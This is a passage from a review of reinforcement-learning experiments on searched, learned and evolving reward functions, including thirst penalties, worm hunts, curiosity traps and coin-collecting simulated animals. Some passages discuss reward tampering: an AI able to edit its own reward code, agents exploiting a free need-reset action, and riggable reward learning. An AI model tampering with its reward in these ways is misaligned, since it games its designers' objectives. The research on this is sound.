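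His best evidence is that people seldom fight their homeostatic drives. But he concedes that many would probably remove these loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building tolerance. People cannot easily reach their own hypothalamus, so their usual compliance does not show what they would do with full access. People who take disulfiram or naltrexone have limited access, and they use it to weaken a reward. An AI that could edit its own code would have far more access than either group.

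## Experiments that search for a reward and then keep it fixed

An agent whose reward function stays fixed for life cannot manipulate how that function is learned, although it can still exploit the function's mistakes. A good function must be found first, and since the early 1990s researchers have done this by *reward search*, in which a computer tries many reward functions on learning agents and keeps those whose agents reach the highest fitness.

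### Two loops

A reward search runs one loop inside another. The outer loop proposes a reward function. In the inner loop, a new agent starts with no memories and learns from that reward over its whole lifetime. A fitness function then scores that lifetime. The agent never receives the score, but the outer loop uses it to select which reward functions to keep or vary.

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) reports an early experiment of this kind. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), each agent had two neural networks, and evolution set the starting connections of both. One network chose actions and the other evaluated how things were going. Learning adjusted the action network using the second network's evaluations, while the evaluation network stayed the same from birth to death.

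Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that the mechanism by which an animal judges its actions must evolve together with those actions. *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), supplied a general definition of what such a process is looking for. Singh and colleagues wrote it as a formula a year later:

*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], where *E* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩

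- *A* is the agent, including its learning algorithm and settings. *A*(*r*) is that agent with reward function *r*.
- *R* is the set of reward functions the agent could have.
- *P* is a probability distribution over environments, and *E* is one environment drawn from it.
- *h* is the history of everything the agent observes and does in its life. ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩ is the distribution of histories that can result when *A*(*r*) lives in *E*, since chance affects what happens.
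- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and histories, and "arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average. That function is *r*\*, the *optimal reward function*.

Which reward is best depends on *P*. Suppose an agent rewarded only for food eats 40 meals per life in a valley and 10 on a hillside, while an agent rewarded for food and exploration eats 35 and 25. If the two places are equally common, the second reward is better, with an average of 30 meals against 25. If nine lives in ten take place in the valley, the first reward is better, with an average of 37 meals against 34.

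Singh and colleagues require *R* to include a reward for fitness itself, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than that one. The informative results of the experiments are therefore the size of its advantage and which outcomes it scores.

### Rewards for water and for play

In the first 2009 experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. These locations vary between lifetimes. Each meal adds one point of fitness, while drinking adds none. However, the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, it has a 10 percent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

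Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Lives lasted 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards made agents drink so much that they ate too little. Each agent learned the water's location from scratch, through its value function.

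Part of the benefit came from how the agent learned. A reward of zero for hunger and a positive reward for eating worked very badly, while a small negative reward for hunger worked much better. The agent's estimates of value start near zero, so if each hungry step brings a small negative reward, actions it has tried soon look worse than actions it hasn't, and it explores. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner as well as the world, which was Vromen's objection to Robson's model.

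In the second experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Open boxes closed again after ten steps on average. In one version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so the agent could not raise its fitness in the first half of its life.

The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version penalized a hungry step less when a box had just opened (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of life opening boxes, so they had already learned about the boxes when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, whereas agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two, which took less time than waiting. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open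 even more of the time, but their agents did not stop to eat.

Singh and colleagues contrast this reward for opening boxes with a *shaping reward*, a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Adding a shaping reward is equivalent to giving the agent different starting values, which experience eventually erases. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes might therefore have faded before the food appeared. This is a problem for Cannell's suggestion that evolution stores innate knowledge in starting values, at least for behaviour that becomes useful only late in life.

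The experimenters still chose which features a reward could depend on, so the search only had to find the right reward values for thirst and boxes, not identify those features as relevant. The experimenters also set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be better than waiting.

### Searching with programs and with robots

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) relaxed that restriction a little. It used the same food-and-water world, but used genetic programming to evolve small programs that computed the reward. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the search found a better reward than the earlier search had, because it was not limited to a coarse set of numbers. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the search took about ten generations to catch up and then did slightly better.

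Niekum also added up to four inputs of random numbers unrelated to the task. These slowed the search only a little, so the experimenter need not know in advance exactly which features matter, as long as the useful ones are among the inputs. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) expect reward search to help most when agents face many different environments, when an environment changes, or when lives are short.

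Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, searched for rewards using three real wheeled robots. The robots, each 22 centimetres long, shared a walled field of 6 by 5 metres with battery packs and four obstacles. The experimenters fixed the rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging and "mating", in which two robots exchanged software genes by infrared. Evolution set additional rewards based on what the robots saw.

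The robots evolved rewards for the sight of battery packs and of other robots, which made them approach both. In one setting, all three robots learned to forage after about 130 minutes. The hand-written fixed rewards acted as constraints that each robot had to satisfy while it pursued the evolved ones. When Uchibe and Doya removed the constraints, a robot that maximised its evolved reward only wandered about, so the evolved rewards were useful only as additions to the fixed ones.

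### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explain that a reward for something other than fitness can raise fitness because it makes up for the agent's limits, such as poor memory or an inability to plan far ahead.

They tested this with an agent that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of moves ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, a reward for eating gives it no reason to prefer one move to another. The search could add a second reward for doing something the agent had not done recently:

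recency reward = 1 − 1/*c*

Here *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The recency reward is 0 when *c* is 1, 0.5 when *c* is 2 and 0.9 when *c* is 10. Like the curiosity rule, it is a fixed rule whose output depends on the agent's history.

Sorg and colleagues ran a separate search for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent moves at random, so no reward can help it. From depth 8 it can always plan a route to the worm, and it needed only the reward for eating. At the depths in between, the searched reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two moves further ahead.

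The benefit disappears at depth 8 because an agent that can work out which behaviour yields the most fitness will follow it if fitness is its reward, and no other reward can improve on that. Sorg and colleagues present the general claim as a conjecture and support it with this one demonstration, but Samuelson and Swinkels proved a similar result for their own model.

Poor memory produced a larger effect. Singh and colleagues hid the worm until the agent was on the same square, and gave the agent a learning method that could not keep track of which corridors it had just checked. It expected worms wherever it had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, the average number of worms eaten was:

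| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found by the search | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function gave 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for actions not taken recently, so the agent could receive more for repeating an old action than for eating, the only event that counted towards its fitness. In a longer run of the same task by Sorg and colleagues, an agent that remembered where it had looked ate about 50% more worms than the agent using the reward found by search, so the reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

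Sorg and colleagues designed the worm tasks themselves, so they also tried a standard problem in which a jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. A reward for height, found by search, improved learning with every representation of the arm's position except the crudest.

They also moved a reward from one task to another. In the first task, the agent could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. With eating as its only reward, it kept walking in and out of the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the second task, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and it kept trying to push through. The search could reward or penalise places where the agent's predictions were poor, and in both tasks it selected a heavy penalty, which led the agent to take the longer route.

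| Reward | Dark room: worms per 1,000 steps | Fan: worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Found in the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Found with the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Approximate best possible | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other task as in its own. The penalty is roughly the reverse of the curiosity rule. Curiosity suits a learner whose predictions will improve, but this agent could not learn how the dark room or the fan worked. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary because both tasks used the same learner, which had much the same difficulty in each.

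### A searched reward on an unseen task

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) ran a stricter test of transfer. Metoyer published the search settings, the final tests and the rule for choosing a winner before any search results existed.

The agents lived in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. The searched reward followed the drive-reduction rule described earlier, but its four needs were for events and not for food or warmth. The events were seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or box. Three numbers described each need:

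- its *weight*, which could be negative, so that the event became unpleasant;
- its *relief*, the amount by which the event lowered the need;
- its *refill rate*, the speed at which the need grew back.

This gave twelve numbers to search over. The agent learned from the sum of this intrinsic reward and a reward for completing the task.

Two search methods each tried 120 candidates. One drew them at random, and the other, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, concentrated on the region where earlier candidates did well. Each candidate had three runs on each of two training tasks, which makes 1,440 runs. Metoyer then retested the three best candidates from each method in another 120 runs, for a total of 1,560. The score for a run was the agent's average success rate over all of training, from 0 to 1, so both fast learning and eventual success raised it.

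CMA-ES had produced the highest score in the search, 0.707 against 0.610 for random search. In the retest on new runs, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than before and all three random-search finalists scored higher. The CMA-ES winner scored 0.596 and the random-search winner scored 0.632. When a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, some of them will be high by luck. This may explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. Metoyer did not test an explanation for either change.

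For the final evaluation, the agents were also tested on a task that was not used in the search. They had to open the door of a side room to find a key, and then open a locked door. Metoyer compared the CMA-ES reward with the random-search reward, the task reward alone, and the task reward plus a novelty bonus. A fifth reward, which Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier study, served as a reference. Each figure below is the average score over 20 runs, with the number of runs that solved the task in brackets.

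| Reward | Unseen task | First training task | Second training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Task reward only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Designed by hand | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

The CMA-ES reward beat all three registered alternatives on the unseen task. It also beat the task reward and the novelty bonus on both training tasks. Metoyer had predicted that it would also beat the random-search reward on each of those tasks, but both predictions failed.

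The searched reward's score of 0.457 is a large improvement on 0.004, but only 4 of the 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all 20 under the hand-designed reward. On this task, the hand-designed reward counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door, so Metoyer had in effect told the agent which events mattered. On the second training task, it counted picking up any object and opening any door, and it did much worse than the searched reward.

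Metoyer suggests that the difference arises because an agent receives the searched reward only for the first door it opens in each episode. On the unseen task, the agent may use up that reward on the side room and have no further incentive to open the locked door. In the hand-designed reward, the need for doors kept refilling until the agent opened the right one. Nobody has tested this explanation. The two rewards differ both in the events they count and in whether the need refills, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

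The success of random search suggests that a useful reward here was easy to specify. Among all 240 candidates, the better ones tended to have positive weights for pickups and for doors, and no refill for either. About one random candidate in sixteen has all four of these features, so 120 draws should include seven or eight. If these features account for most of a reward's success, a few yes-or-no instructions could greatly change what an agent learns, and genes could more easily supply such a reward. But Metoyer noticed the pattern only after the search and did not test it separately.

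### A free way to satisfy every need

Metoyer then tested new agents with the CMA-ES reward in grid worlds where an action that normally does nothing instead set all four needs to zero, without penalty. Everitt and colleagues would call using this action tampering with the inputs to the reward.

The reset was attractive because it gave the agent its reward immediately. All needs start an episode at 0.5, and drive is the weighted sum of their squares. Picking up an object reduces the pickup need, which has a weight of 0.632, to zero, so the first pickup gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16. The first drop likewise gives 0.24, the first new view 0.14 and the first door 0.10. An agent that does all four things receives 0.64. An agent that uses the reset on its first step receives the same 0.64, and pickups, drops and doors then give no reward for the rest of the episode.

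The average score on the first training task fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, as Metoyer had predicted. Only 4 of 20 agents solved the task with the reset, compared with all 20 without it. Agents with no intrinsic reward scored higher, at 0.286, although that comparison used different runs and was not one of the registered tests. The failing agents earned slightly more intrinsic reward, with 0.637 per episode against 0.592.

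Late in training, these agents used the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, compared with 14.3 percent for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions, so they had not become fixated on it. Their other choices were still close to random. They seem to have failed mainly because they never learned what to do. This fits the arithmetic, since the reset removes the small rewards that would have led them to the key and the door. But this explanation does not account for why they did worse than agents that never had those rewards.

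The result is also relevant to Millidge's argument that homeostatic rewards are safer because each success makes the next less rewarding. Metoyer's reward had this property, and no agent could get more than 0.64 from it in an episode. Even with this limit, the reward stopped being useful as soon as the agent had an easier way to collect it.

### Changes inside and outside the search

The boxes and the reset both change what the agent's world offers, but the fixed reward worked only with the boxes because only that change had occurred during the search for a reward. Singh and colleagues tested every reward in lives where food appeared halfway through, so rewards that prepared the agent for it scored well. Metoyer's search tested no candidate with a working reset, so it did not favor rewards that would still work with one. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the search and using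 training tasks that differ more from one another. This would not help with exploits that nobody foresees.

In nature, each animal's environment includes other animals, which also evolve. Abrantes and colleagues point out that the best reward function therefore keeps changing, and evolution may never catch up with it. They also note that running two loops takes a lot of computation. They propose dropping the outer loop and rewarding each agent directly for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies carried by relatives. They acknowledge that this is possible only in a simulation, where the programmer can count the genes.

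This kind of reward search can show that a fixed reward transfers, as it did between the dark room and the fan and, less completely, to Metoyer's unseen task, but not that a fixed reward is better than an adaptable one, because every candidate reward stays the same throughout the agent's life. The comparison would be useful for Metoyer's locked door, where an agent that could revise its reward might learn that the second door matters more than the first. Given the reset, the same agent might learn to stop rewarding empty needs, or it might come to value the reset itself. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) took a step towards such a test in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, with a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's life.

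## Experiments in which the reward changes as the agent learns

Researchers have built several kinds of agent whose rewards change during their lifetimes. In the mildest case, the rule for calculating reward stays the same and only the amount it gives changes. In the most radical proposal, the agent chooses its own reward function.

### Curiosity and the television

Suppose the curiosity rule described earlier sets the reward to the square of the prediction error, and the agent predicts with the Rescorla–Wagner rule and a learning fraction of 0.2. The reward for looking at a lamp with a constant brightness of 1 is 1 on the first look, 0.64 on the second and 0.41 on the third. By the eleventh look it is about 0.01, so the agent has good reason to look elsewhere.

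A television showing random static never becomes boring in this way. For simplicity, the static here is a single dot that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. Even the best prediction, 0.5, is always off by 0.5, and an agent using this learning rule receives a reward of about 0.28 per look however long it watches. From the fourth look onwards, the lamp gives a smaller reward than that. A curious agent that finds a television may therefore stop exploring and keep watching it.

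*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trap for agents that seek control over their surroundings. Such an agent might never stop flipping a switch with many settings, because it is easy to manipulate and responds at once.

One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself, because the error on static never falls for long. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) traces this idea to Oudeyer and colleagues and adds that such reductions are hard to measure when the error is very noisy.

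*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 rewards of this kind in a deliberately simple test. Each of the agent's actions produced a noisy sample of a different hidden number, and a separate learner tried to predict each number. The numbers drifted between −50 and 50. Some were easy to predict and others were impossible to predict, and the agent was not told when this changed.

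Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in a prediction, were the most reliable. They needed learners that sped up when progress was possible and slowed down when it was not, which Linke and colleagues call "introspective". In the television example, a learner with a constant learning fraction of 0.2 changes its prediction by 0.1 on average each time it looks at the static, so a reward for change alone again keeps the agent watching. If the learner cuts its fraction to 0.01 after failing to improve, each look changes the prediction by only 0.005, and the static gives almost no reward.

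That remedy is internal to the agent, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that no internal remedy can be complete. The paper proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy. When energy runs low, the agent's movements become unreliable and it has to go and recharge. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and an agent that left the television to recharge could still come back to it.

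### Why a moving reward is hard to learn from

Curiosity also causes problems without a television. Suppose the agent learns the lamp's value from the rewards it gets for looking, again with a fraction of 0.2. After ten looks it expects a reward of about 0.12, roughly ten times what it will get from the next look. The value function always lags behind the changing reward, and the agent causes much of the change itself, because each look improves the prediction and lowers the reward for looking again.

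An agent that has stopped choosing an action because the reward was low will also fail to notice if the hidden number drifts and becomes worth learning again. Linke and colleagues therefore used methods that kept trying every action from time to time and never stopped updating their estimates of the reward.

### A timetable for rewards

The next step is to let the rule itself change, but on a schedule. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in small grid worlds a task reward plus three others, loosely modelled on stages of human development:

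- *agency*, a reward for any action that changes the agent's position, direction or load;
- *novelty*, a reward that shrinks each time the agent revisits a situation;
- *reactivity*, a reward for being close to the goal.

Fifteen numbers defined a schedule for how the weights of these three rewards rose and fell during training. Four evolutionary methods searched for the best schedule, using one random starting point for the agent. Each winning schedule was then tested in ten training runs with different starting points, although one of these had already been used in the search. In the first task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. The second task had three rooms and two doors. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the agent succeeds faster.

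| Schedule | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |

The best gains over the task reward were 0.076 and 0.031, while the standard deviation between runs was mostly around 0.1. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did no significance tests because ten runs were too few. On the second task, the search stopped improving within its first batch of candidates, so evolution did no better than random choice there.

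Agents with the supposedly natural order of rewards never completed either task, possibly because an agent close to the goal earns a small reward at every step until it finishes. At a weight of 1, this reward is at most 0.003 per step, and about 330 steps of waiting at that rate would earn as much as the largest possible task reward. Nobody has tested this explanation.

All the evolved schedules started with novelty weighted most heavily, and none followed the order of human development. The weights depended only on how far training had gone, so these reward functions still count as fixed in advance.

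### Adjusting a reward by gradient

Changing the reward function from experience requires a method for choosing the direction of each change. An evolutionary search can only compare whole reward functions, but a *gradient* method calculates how a small change to each number in the function would affect the outside reward, the score that the designer cares about.

In an invented example, an agent chooses between two levers with equal probability. The left lever gives an outside reward of 1 and the right lever gives none. The agent learns only from its intrinsic reward, which is η for the left lever and zero for the right. The value of η starts at zero.

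1. The agent tries the levers and updates its policy. With η at zero, the odds stay even.
2. The program calculates how a different η would have changed that update. With η at 0.4, the agent's preference for the left lever would have risen by 0.1.
3. The program calculates what this would have done to the outside reward. A preference of 0.1 raises the chance of pressing left from 0.5 to 0.525, so the average outside reward rises by 0.025.
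4. Dividing 0.025 by 0.4 gives a slope of about 0.06. The slope is positive, so the program raises η a little, and the agent goes on learning from the new reward.

In general, the slope is the product of two effects:

effect of η on outside reward = effect of η on the policy × effect of the policy on outside reward

If pressing left had cost the designer 1, the second effect would have been negative and η would have fallen.

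In 2010, Sorg and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for agents that plan. They passed the gradient back through the planning calculation that turns rewards into choices. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) passed the gradient back through the policy update, as in the example, and used neural networks with far more parameters.

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, also from 2010, Dabney and Barto passed the gradient back through every update of an agent's value function and changed the reward only between lives. They reused the food-and-water world and the boxes from the early reward searches. Starting from random rewards, they found rewards about as good as those from exhaustive search after 30 lives for the boxes and a little over 100 for food and water. The food-and-water search took minutes, compared with hours for older methods.

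Another experiment, in a world with one goal, used an accurate value function as the reward. This did no better than a random negative reward, because the agent found a loop of high-value squares and stayed in it. A reward based on changes in value worked well. Suppose two neighbouring squares have values of 0.8 and 0.9. An agent rewarded with these values gets 1.7 for every round trip between them. If it is rewarded only for the *change* in value, it gains 0.1 one way and loses 0.1 on the way back, so the loop gives no net reward.

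The result points to a risk with acquired rewards. If a cue's learned value simply became a reward, an animal might keep returning to the cue and never go on to the food.

### A fixed rule with a memory

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used gradients to find rewards that would serve an agent over a lifetime of many episodes. Their reward function was a neural network with a memory, which took in everything the agent had seen and done since its lifetime began. Each new agent started with a random policy, so only the reward function carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

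A lifetime could include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through. Zheng and colleagues therefore traced the reward's effect through a limited number of updates and used a second network to estimate the remaining outside reward. They then trained new agents on the finished reward in four grid worlds.

**Hidden goal.** An invisible goal stayed in one place throughout each agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward drew agents to unvisited places until they found the goal, and then only to the goal. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept pushing agents to explore after they had found it.

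In an experiment with three objects, A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always bad or neutral, and C was always good or neutral. The learned reward led agents to try A and C once each, then return to whichever was better. It discouraged them from ever trying B.

In the key-and-boxes experiment, the objects were now in boxes, and the agent needed a key to open them. The key had no value of its own. Agents trained on the external reward never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as a strategy designed by hand.

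A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's usual behavior became negative. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted quickly after the swap.

The search, rather than the designers, therefore produced the curiosity in the first world. The search also included many lives with a swap every 250 episodes, so the last result shows preparation for a familiar kind of change. A swap at an unfamiliar time would be a harder test.

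The learned reward also worked for agents unlike those it was trained on. It still helped when the controls were reversed (left swapped with right, and up with down), when agents gained four diagonal moves, and when they used a different learning algorithm. Methods that transferred a policy did badly with reversed controls because the policy had been learned for the original ones. With the original controls, however, the best of those methods did better than the learned reward, because its agents could act well from the start, while agents given only the reward first had to learn how to get it.

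Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network's weights, then kept them fixed throughout the lives of the agents used to test it. Two of these agents could still get different intrinsic rewards for approaching object A, because they had seen A yield different task rewards. The network was a fixed rule that took the agent's history as an input, as curiosity rewards do. The network's memory made this rule unusually flexible, and performance fell sharply without that memory.

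### Changing the rule within one life

In the experiments by Sorg and colleagues, the reward function changed during the agent's lifetime. The task was the worm hunt described earlier, and the agents again planned a fixed number of moves ahead. At first, the program rewarded them only for eating. After every step, it adjusted the reward function to encourage choices that had led to worms.

A worm was never more than six moves away, so agents that planned six moves ahead gained nothing from the adjustments. Agents that planned fewer moves ahead did much better than similar agents with a fixed reward. When the program could set a separate reward for every action in every situation, agents at all planning depths approached the best possible rate of eating. With a more compact reward function, based on recency rewards like the one in the earlier worm experiments, agents that planned three to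 five moves ahead reached the best rate sooner, but agents that planned fewer than three moves ahead never reached it. A reward function with few adjustable numbers is quicker to learn but may not be able to represent the reward that the agent needs.

In another test, the agents planned as if there were no walls between the corridors. Changing the reward eventually made up for this error, but it took more than ten times as long. Planning further ahead with the false map slowed the agents down even more.

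Sorg and colleagues proved that a sufficiently detailed reward function can make a planner behave in any way, no matter how wrong its model of the world is. This makes it less clear what counts as a reward. An agent that plans zero moves ahead favours the action with the highest reward, so adjusting its reward function is the same as adjusting its policy. Sorg and colleagues point out that their method then becomes an existing method for learning a policy directly.

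The 2018 neural-network method added its learned reward to the outside reward. It improved learning in all 15 Atari video games tried and in four of five simulated-robot tasks. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) notes that the method needs careful tuning.

All these gradient methods need an outside score during the agent's life to determine which way to change the reward, but animals receive no such score.

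### Rewards that mothers revise and pass on

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) used no outside score. Its simulated animals, called Ents, lived for at most 200 seconds in a world with plants and energy costs. They had to eat to stay alive and meet another Ent to reproduce. The experiment ended if the population died out.

An Ent's reward had seven parts. Three were for food, offspring and pain, and four were for gaining or losing items that Ents could hold or exchange, including coins:

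reward = food × θ(food) + offspring × θ(offspring) + pain × θ(pain) + change in each item × θ(item)

Each θ is a coefficient that sets how much the outcome counts. The starting values included 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for pain and 0.3 for a coin. An Ent inherited its coefficients from its mother, together with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When it became a mother itself, the following happened for every part except pain:

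- If it had collected more reward of that kind than expected, it passed on a higher coefficient and a higher expectation.
- If it had collected less, it passed on a lower coefficient and a lower expectation.

The step size was fixed in advance and did not depend on the size of the surprise. The coefficient for coins moved by 0.0114 per step, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.04 needed about 23 more downward steps than upward ones along a line of descent.

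On its own, this rule would reinforce bad behavior, since a mother that wasted her life collecting coins would leave her offspring valuing coins even more. Differences in the number of offspring correct this. Ents that collect too many coins have less time to eat and mate, so they pass on their raised coefficients less often than other ents pass on lowered ones. Bailey compares the result to a majority vote.

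### The coin test

Coins were useless in themselves, but Ents found them rewarding at first. When the Ents' behaviour was fixed, a supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds did no harm, but 50 or more always wiped out the population. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 coins every 10 seconds. After 10,000 seconds it had reached 150 in the fast version and 107 in the slow one. The table shows how many populations survived and, where none survived, the average time to collapse in brackets.

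| What could change | Fast rise | Slow rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Bodies, by evolution | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 |

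All populations survived when the supply stayed at 10. Learning with a fixed reward delayed the collapse but never prevented it. In the populations that survived by changing both their behaviour and their rewards, the coin coefficient ended at 0.03 to 0.04, while the food and offspring coefficients stayed close to their starting values. Ents still picked up a coin if one was nearby but did not give up food for it.

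Letting the Ents' bodies evolve made things worse when coins increased quickly. Bailey suggests that harmful variations in their bodies shrank the population before the rewards had time to adjust. When coins increased slowly, evolution produced so many small, short-lived Ents that they could collect nearly all the coins and still survive.

The test shows that correcting a bad reward can save a population, but not that every fixed reward would have failed. Bailey chose the starting coin reward to be harmful. In a separate run, Ents that had never seen coins began with a coefficient of 0.001. They ignored the coins and lived through the fast rise, so a low reward fixed from the start would probably have been enough.

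### Vitamins, poisons and new items

Bailey next gave the coins direct effects, making them either "vitamins", which added energy and made reproduction more likely, or "poisons", which did the reverse. The coefficient for vitamins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations tested, taking about 4,000 seconds for strong vitamins and 8,000 for weak ones. The coefficient for food fell to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, as Ents came to live on vitamins. Bailey never took the vitamins away again to test whether the Ents could recover their appetite for food before they starved.

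With a weak poison and a slow rise in supply, 9 of 12 populations survived and the coefficient fell to 0.01. With a strong poison and a fast rise, all 12 died out, after about 5,000 seconds on average. The poison's strength and the speed of the rise changed together, so the results cannot show which one caused the extinctions.

The last test introduced items that the Ents had never met. Coins and vitamins each appeared in a population whose coefficient for them was close to zero. The coefficient for coins stayed near zero for 20,000 seconds, while the one for vitamins began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached its maximum at about 15,000. A population can therefore acquire a strong reward for something new if a few members pick it up by chance and have more offspring as a result.

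### What stays fixed in Bailey's world

Much of the Ents' reward function never changes. The coefficient for pain stays at −1, and Bailey describes it as an anchor for the others. The seven parts of the reward, the step sizes and the limits on each coefficient are also fixed. The step sizes had to be chosen carefully, because steps that were too large drove the coefficients to their limits whatever the Ents experienced. The "new" items already had a place in the reward function, with a coefficient that could rise. Bailey discusses letting Ents add a part when they meet something surprising, but did not build this.

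All Ents shared one policy, which was trained on everyone's rewards and could not observe their coefficients. An Ent with a low coin coefficient therefore had no special tendency to avoid coins. Its coefficient mattered because it shifted the average reward from which the whole population learned, so it is misleading to picture each Ent revising its own desires. The published procedure does update a mother's own coefficients when she gives birth, but most of the effect falls on her descendants.

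The experiments lack an important control in which reward coefficients mutate randomly and undergo selection. In the conditions with evolution, bodies could mutate but reward coefficients could not. Random mutation and selection of the coefficients might also have lowered the reward for coins, so it is impossible to tell how much the mothers' experience contributed.

An Ent's behaviour affects what its descendants will find rewarding, so the process is riggable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues. Bailey looked for signs that Ents in a stable world were driving up their own coefficients and found no systematic rise. He suggests that the need to survive may limit this. Steep discounting may also explain it, since a reward ten seconds away was worth less than 1 percent of its full value to an Ent. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards would have more reason to interfere with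 the process.

### An agent that chooses its own reward

Gershman proposes giving the agent control of the reward function. The agent picks a goal, such as reaching a certain place, and gets a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Once it has reached the goal and learned how to get there, it picks another.

This needs a standard for comparing goals. If the agent compared them by expected reward, it would choose the nearest easy goal again and again. Gershman suggests *expected prediction error*, the total by which the agent's results will exceed its predictions. Most terms in that total cancel, leaving a simple difference:

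score of a goal = its true value under the agent's policy − the agent's current estimate of that value

Here are three goals for a robot, with invented values:

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room it knows well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A ledge it has only just become able to reach | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The moon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the ledge. As it learns the route, its estimate rises to 0.6, the score falls to zero and the robot chooses another goal. Such an agent should not watch the television for long, because good and bad surprises count with opposite signs and cancel out once the agent knows how often each picture appears.

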